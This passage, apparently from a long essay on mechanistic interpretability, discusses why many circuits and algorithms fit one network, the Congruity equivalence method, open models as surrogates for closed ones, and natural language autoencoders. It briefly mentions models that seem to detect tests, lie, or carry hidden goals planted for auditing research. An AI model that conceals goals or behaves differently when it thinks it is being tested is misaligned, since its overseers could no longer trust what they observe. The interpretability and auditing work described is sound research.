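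Interventions did a little better. In *poking and editing the circuits*, the researchers changed the same unit in the network and in the circuit, and found that circuit 34 tracked the network slightly more closely than circuit 44. Pushing units to extreme values did not help, since most circuits passed, probably because tanh is almost flat there. Extreme changes to units outside the circuits also altered the network's output, which neither circuit could account for.

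Another post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, divides a network into a circuit and everything else, then swaps each part's activations between inputs. Circuit 34 clearly scored best, mainly on the tests of how much the rest of the network mattered. But circuit 34 specifies only a set of units, and several ways of connecting those units had identical scores.

### Two algorithms that pass every swap

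Even the full condition for causal abstraction can leave two algorithms standing. Consider a network whose first hidden layer computes

n = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

t = ReLU(x₁)

and whose second computes

r = ReLU(t − n − a)

s = ReLU(1 − t − n − a)

The output is r + s, and we count anything above 0.5 as a 1.

| x₁, x₂ | n | a | t | r | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
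| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-sided algorithm checks whether only x₁ is 1 (r) and whether only x₂ is 1 (s), and answers 1 if either is true. It passes every swap. The matching algorithm checks whether both inputs are 0 (n) and whether both are 1 (a), and answers 1 if neither is true. It also passes every swap, because whatever values we swap into n and a, r + s is 1 when n and a are both 0, and 0 otherwise.

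These algorithms have different variables and last steps, but both are causal abstractions of the network, because each describes one layer and leaves out the other. Someone who had found only the matching algorithm would be right about every swap it covers, but wrong to conclude that the network never represents which input is 1. Passing the test shows that the network contains the algorithm's steps, but the network may also contain others.

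Preferring the smallest explanation does not always break a tie either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by Méloux and others, describes two minimal explanations that a symmetry of the model turns into each other. The comparing network from earlier has such a symmetry, since swapping its two inputs and its two units leaves it unchanged. An explanation whose only variable is whether x₁ alone is 1 therefore has an equally simple counterpart for x₂. Some people hold that a network implements one particular algorithm even if the evidence cannot identify it. *The Dead Salmons* argues that recovering that algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out.

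### Whether tiny networks are special

Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations for a network rose steeply as they widened its hidden layers. The median went from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping.

Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the counts, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, which also uses small networks trained on logic tasks, reports that wider layers increase the number of equivalent circuits and that simpler tasks leave more redundant circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness.

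Méloux and colleagues also found competing explanations in a larger network trained to recognise handwritten digits. But nobody can list every candidate explanation for a language model, so the evidence from larger networks concerns which parts of a network matter rather than complete algorithms.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 units in three language models with one to two billion parameters. The questions needed two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Copying the 12 units' activations from a question about the main character usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". This worked for 28 questions across the three models, and for 17 of them, two groups with no unit in common could each change the preference alone.

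Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, appearing for 13 of 15 questions, compared with 4 of 13 when it was more sure. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the results. The finding shows that no single group of units is indispensable, but different groups may carry the same information, which would make them copies of one algorithm rather than different algorithms.

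Other work on language models disagrees on this point. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports circuits that do the same task well but have little in common, including one with only three connections, none of which is indispensable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and concludes that they implement the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tests whether its competing circuits are interchangeable and finds that they are not. The last two results could both be right, since the papers built their circuits differently. The number of circuits found for a task does not show whether they are interchangeable.

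In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that larger networks can have a unique answer. They ran interchange interventions on attention heads, using the two-name task from Makelov and colleagues' experiments. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set of heads that could carry the answer contained three of the model's 144. They also tested five models with the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting values. In each of these, exactly one pair of heads was enough.

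Finding a unique smallest set is useful, but it shows where the answer is in the network, not how the network computes it. The smallest set also depends on how often the swaps have to succeed. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, some of the models trained from different starting values needed three heads instead of two. They then certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, with a guarantee that limits the chance of certifying a false claim. However, a claim that a circuit has at most three heads means only that at least one set of three or fewer heads works, so it would still be true if twenty such sets worked.

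### The same algorithm in different notation

Some of the readings that Méloux and colleagues counted may be the same algorithm written in different ways. In the counting network, the second unit is active only when both inputs are 1. We can label its active state 1 and say that the network computes "OR and not AND", or label its inactive state 1 and say that it computes "OR and NAND". These descriptions are equivalent, but if a count treats them as different, each hidden unit can double the count, and six units can multiply it by 64. Dividing 535.8 by 64 would still leave about eight readings per circuit.

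This objection applies less to the 159 mappings because they involve only two algorithms, so most of them must differ in where a variable is, not in what it is.

The two readings with different cut-offs are an intermediate case. With the higher cut-off, u being off means that the inputs are not both 1, and v being off means that at least one is 1. So in both readings, the answer is 1 when at least one input is 1 but not both. The readings share the same logic but assign its two variables to opposite units, and the swap showed that only one assignment was right.

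In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a general rule that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Méloux and colleagues showed that many circuits can match many algorithms, so Sun and Toneva argue that comparing single circuits or single algorithms is ill-defined. They compare whole families of implementations instead.

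By this rule, "OR and not AND" and "OR and NAND" are equivalent, since relabelling a unit turns one into the other in any network. The matching and one-sided algorithms are not equivalent. The counting network can represent the variables of the matching algorithm but not those of the one-sided algorithm, because it cannot distinguish which input is 1. The comparing network can represent the variables of the one-sided algorithm but not those of the matching algorithm, because it cannot distinguish two zeros from two ones.

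Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their method, Congruity, compares two models without anyone having to write down what either computes:

1. Make a variant of each model by changing parts that don't matter to the task, which should leave the interpretation as it was.
2. Measure how well a linear function can turn one model's hidden activations into another's.
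3. Check whether the first model is closer to its own variant than to the second model, and do the same for the second model.
4. Repeat many times and calculate 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of comparisons in which each model was closer to its own variant.

If the models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If both are closer to their own variants 90% of the time, the score is 0.2.

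Sun and Toneva tested this on networks with known mechanisms. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone did little to identify which solution a network used. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution, averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. The scores therefore reflect degrees of similarity, assuming that two ways of sorting are more alike than either is to counting.

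Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with two names, where earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism across the Pythia models and another in GPT-2. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the findings to a larger one. In a more speculative experiment, they compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all words, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation.

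Congruity is open to the problem it addresses, because making variants requires knowing which parts of a model don't matter. Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier circuit studies for GPT-2 and Pythia. If several circuits explain the same behaviour, the choice among them affects the variants. The forum series also found that units outside a circuit can still affect the output if their activations are changed enough.

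Their proofs link similar activations to equivalent interpretations in both directions, but the guarantee weakens as an interpretation lets its implementations vary more. It also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If any map is allowed, as in the proof by Sutter and colleagues, almost every network implements almost every algorithm for its task, and all of those algorithms would be equivalent under the rule.

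## Which uses need a shared mechanism

People use surrogates to predict a network's outputs on familiar inputs, to predict its outputs on unfamiliar inputs, to choose a change to its internals, and to say what it does or does not compute. These uses need different kinds of agreement. The comparing network, used as a surrogate for the counting network, illustrates this. The two networks give the same output whenever the inputs are 0 or 1.

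### Predicting outputs

Someone who only wants the counting network's output on inputs of 0 or 1 can run the comparing network instead, even though its mechanism is different. Similarly, a company that puts a small distilled copy of a large classifier on people's phones needs to know how often the copy will disagree with the original on its customers' inputs. It can estimate this from a random sample of those inputs.

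Matching outputs are a poorer guide to behavior on unfamiliar inputs. The comparing network is already wrong when both inputs are 0.5. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes the same problem in transformers trained on tasks such as completing code and reading strings of balanced brackets. Researchers simplified the transformers' internal states, for example by grouping similar states together. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on test inputs that differed systematically from the training data. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly, and sometimes it did better than the original. The second case is more worrying for an auditor, who could approve a network because its surrogate works.

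A surrogate that predicts outputs on unfamiliar inputs only needs to compute the same function as the model on those inputs. But people usually can't test all the inputs they care about, so they need another reason to expect a match, and a shared mechanism would be one. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites language models that used syntactic shortcuts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The shortcuts worked on ordinary test sentences and failed on controlled ones. A surrogate that used no shortcut could have matched these models on the ordinary sentences but would not have predicted the failures. The paper proposes that claims about a model's internals should predict when the model will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change that.

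### Open models as surrogates for closed ones

Many companies offer their language models only through an interface that returns text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next words. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, researchers at Meta asked when measurements on an open model support claims about a closed one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and treated six of them as closed. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about passages of text. For each question, they recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false". They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed.

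The measure of agreement between two models is r², the squared correlation, which is 0 when two sets of numbers have no linear relationship and 1 when the relationship is perfect. Across the 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and agreement on answers was higher in every pair. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered agreement on the effects to 0.17.

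Random variation between runs explains little of the gap, because even the least repeatable pair could have reached about 0.91. The agreement on sentences was also more than coincidence. For sentences from the passages alone, it was 0.40, and it fell to 0.02 when the researchers shuffled the effects among comparable sentences.

However, the figure of 0.72 overstates how similar the models' answers are. If two models both have log-odds near 5 when the right answer is "true" and near −5 when it is "false", their log-odds will correlate strongly over the whole set, even if one model's confidence on the "true" questions is unrelated to the other's. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison separately for the "true" and "false" questions.

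| Questions | Agreement on answers (r²) | Agreement on sentences (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models correct | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models correct | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap shrank or disappeared within each group and reversed among questions that both models got right. Most of the agreement on answers was therefore about which answer was right rather than how confident to be. Agreement on answers was still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs that agreed more on answers also agreed more on sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

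Internal measurements could be misleading too. The five open models agreed closely on how much attention they paid to each sentence, with a median r² of 0.90. But one model's attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in how deletions changed another model's log-odds, partly because attention is never negative, whereas deleting a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds. Attention predicted the size of the change better, but still accounted for only 14% of the variation among passage sentences. Someone who saw only the attention patterns could easily conclude that the models relied on the same evidence.

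The researchers also looked for questions on which an open model was a good guide to GPT-4o. Using Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate, they picked out the third of questions on which a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer. The two models had the same most influential passage sentence on 82% of these questions, compared with 47% of the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time.

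Qwen was much less useful for explaining a closed model's mistakes when it did not make them too. When a closed model answered one of these questions wrongly, its top sentences matched Qwen's 66–80% of the time, depending on the closed model, if Qwen made the same mistake, but only 40–49% of the time if Qwen was right. An auditor trying to explain a closed model's mistake therefore needs a surrogate that makes the same mistake.

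The gap between answers and sentences also appeared on most of the other question sets. But these tests show which parts of the input matter, not how a model processes them. The tests could not include Claude or GPT-5 models because those models return no probabilities.

### Choosing an internal edit

Suppose we want the counting network to output 1 only when x₁ alone is 1. In the comparing network, we could get this result by removing the second unit, which is active only when x₂ alone is 1. But removing the counting network's second unit leaves its output on (0, 1) at 1 and raises its output on (1, 1) from 0 to 2. No change to its output weights would work, because its hidden activations are the same on (1, 0) and (0, 1).

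How closely a surrogate has to match the network's internals depends on the edit. Suppose a network stores a person's city as a number p and their employer as a number q, and a surrogate describes the same state by p + q and p − q. The surrogate has all the information, so we could use it to sort people by city. But if we raise p + q by 2 and leave p − q alone, p and q both rise by 1, so an edit meant to change the city also changes the employer.

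Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that sorting inputs into two classes can work despite this kind of mixing. Steering a model, which means pushing its activations in some direction to change its behaviour, may need only the right group of directions, while changing a single fact needs the individual variable. They leave open how little each task needs in practice.

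An edit can also work when nobody knows the mechanism. Researchers can make a language model refuse more requests by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Joshi and colleagues accept that this controls refusal, but note that the vector may mix several concepts and need not represent a variable the model uses. They also cite edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt. Anyone who can edit the original model can test for such failures directly, so a surrogate used to find edits doesn't have to be right every time. But a surrogate that matches only the original's outputs gives little basis for choosing which edits to try.

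### Saying what the network computes

A claim about what a network computes can be false even if the surrogate it is based on predicts every output. For example, the cross-layer transcoder trained on the hand-built XOR network replaced two steps of the computation with a lookup table. Someone who read the transcoder literally would wrongly conclude that the network looks up its answers.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a better test of such a claim. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic researchers used a replacement model to trace this answer and found a feature for Texas that became active at an intermediate step. When they suppressed that feature in the original model and put in one for California, the model answered Sacramento. Memorising "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair would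 not explain this change.

The result supports the claim that the model can reach its answer through the state. It gives less support to the claim that the model doesn't also recall the answer directly, because a network can have two routes to the same output. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that showing an intervention on a component is enough to change a behaviour does not show that the behaviour depends on that component.

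Šekrst and Geld compare a replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that biologists study in place of humans. Findings about the mouse apply to people only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and Šekrst and Geld say that researchers seldom test this. They argue that we can learn from a surrogate chosen for its matching outputs only what we could learn from the original's behaviour. This is a fair warning, although Ameisen and colleagues also tested their replacement model by changing activations. Šekrst and Geld regard the Texas experiment as the best standard available, because the original model produced the answer "Sacramento", but they add that the features the researchers changed still belonged to the transcoder.

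Šekrst and Geld's main concern is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. It has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can score well by identifying an activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. For example, a description might say that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of "sorry" is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

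The Anthropic researchers have a partial answer. They edited a description of a planned rhyme to say "mouse" instead of "rabbit", and used the resulting change in the rebuilt activation to steer the model. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence here came from the model's behaviour, not from the rebuilding score. They are right, and their reply shows how to check a description: edit it, steer the model with the resulting change, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

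Some claims are difficult to check even this way, such as the occasional description of a model as believing that it is being tested. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, such descriptions became less common, as expected. But a state that recorded only how artificial a prompt looked would have changed in the same way. The experiment shows that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that the model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld recommend publishing the two parts of each description separately and treating untested claims about what an activation does as hypotheses.

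### Whether right predictions are enough

In the online discussion of the hand-built XOR network, the reader and the researchers disagreed about whether unfaithfulness matters if every prediction is right. The researchers thought it did, because an account of the wrong circuit is still false. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is closer to the researchers' position, since it requires a mechanistic explanation to be causal, falsifiable and ontic, meaning that it describes things that really exist in the network.

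The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because people do more with a network than run it on new inputs. A loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n and the formula n(n + 1)/2 agree for every n when the computer can store numbers of any size. Suppose we move both to a device that can only store whole numbers up to 255 and wraps around after that. For n = 20, the loop's running totals never go above 210, so it still gives the right answer. The formula computes 20 × 21 = 420, which wraps around to 164, and half of that is 82. Someone who thought the loop used the formula would wrongly predict that it returns 82.

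Developers often store a trained network's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, so this is a realistic change, as are retraining and removing units. A reader could count all of these as new situations and still say that only predictions matter. In the remaining cases, no change that anyone will ever make would reveal a difference between the surrogate and the network. A false account of the mechanism does no practical harm there, but it is still a wrong answer for a scientist who wants to know which method the network found.

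Nobody can check a surrogate's predictions on inputs they haven't thought of, which is the greater problem for the reader's view. For example, the lookup tables for the XOR network disagreed on an input outside the training data, while the two-step account predicted the network's mistake. So even people who care only about predictions have a reason to find out the mechanism.

### Explanations as tools

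Pragmatists hold that an explanation only has to help people predict and control something. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* connects this view with the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. If pragmatists are right, it is less of a problem that thousands of explanations can fit one small network, since any that helps with prediction and control is good enough. Physicists already accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe motion using different quantities but make identical predictions.

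Some interpretability researchers have adopted a version of this view. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable and chosen because success on them should help with a larger goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

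The best objection comes from Joshi and colleagues, who argue that success on a proxy task tells us about the larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. For example, a probe that detects lies in a set of test conversations might be responding to dishonesty, or to an unusual tone that happened to go with the lies in that set. Either probe would pass the test, but only the one that responds to dishonesty would work on a model that lies in an ordinary tone. Control can therefore depend on knowing what the probe detects.

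A pragmatist can reply that using more varied proxies solves the problem, and for many purposes this is enough. This is harder to do for behaviour that a model might conceal. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a test model and see whether a method finds it, but, as Šekrst and Geld point out, they don't have a known answer to check against for a model in public use. Šekrst and Geld also say that their argument holds on a pragmatist view of explanation. If someone wants to learn whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal, an account that gets this wrong fails by the pragmatist's own standard.

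### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels, following Judea Pearl. A claim can be about what occurs together, what happens when someone intervenes, or what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not establish claims at a higher one. For example, if a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, the layer contains information about refusal, but only an intervention can show that those activations affect refusal.

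Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers about models' internals and found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and its result depended on how the team interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The surrogate and the network give the same outputs on n random inputs | They disagree on at most about 3/n of inputs from the same source, with 95% confidence |
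| They give the same outputs on inputs where rival accounts differ | The rivals that predicted other outputs are wrong |
| Deleting parts of the input has similar effects on both | Both depend on the same parts of those inputs |
| Their attention patterns match | Their attention blocks read from the same parts of the input |
| A probe can recover a quantity from the network's activations | The activations contain information about that quantity |
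| The surrogate matches the output of every layer | It approximates what each layer produces on inputs like those tested |
| Changing an internal state of the network changes its output as predicted | That state can affect the output in that way on the inputs tested |
| Interchange interventions give the predicted answers, and the alignment passes the controls | The algorithm describes steps the network takes on the inputs tested, though the network may also take others |
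| Two networks of the same architecture match exactly on an open set of inputs, and both meet the conditions of a uniqueness theorem | They have the same parameters up to symmetry, and therefore the same mechanism |
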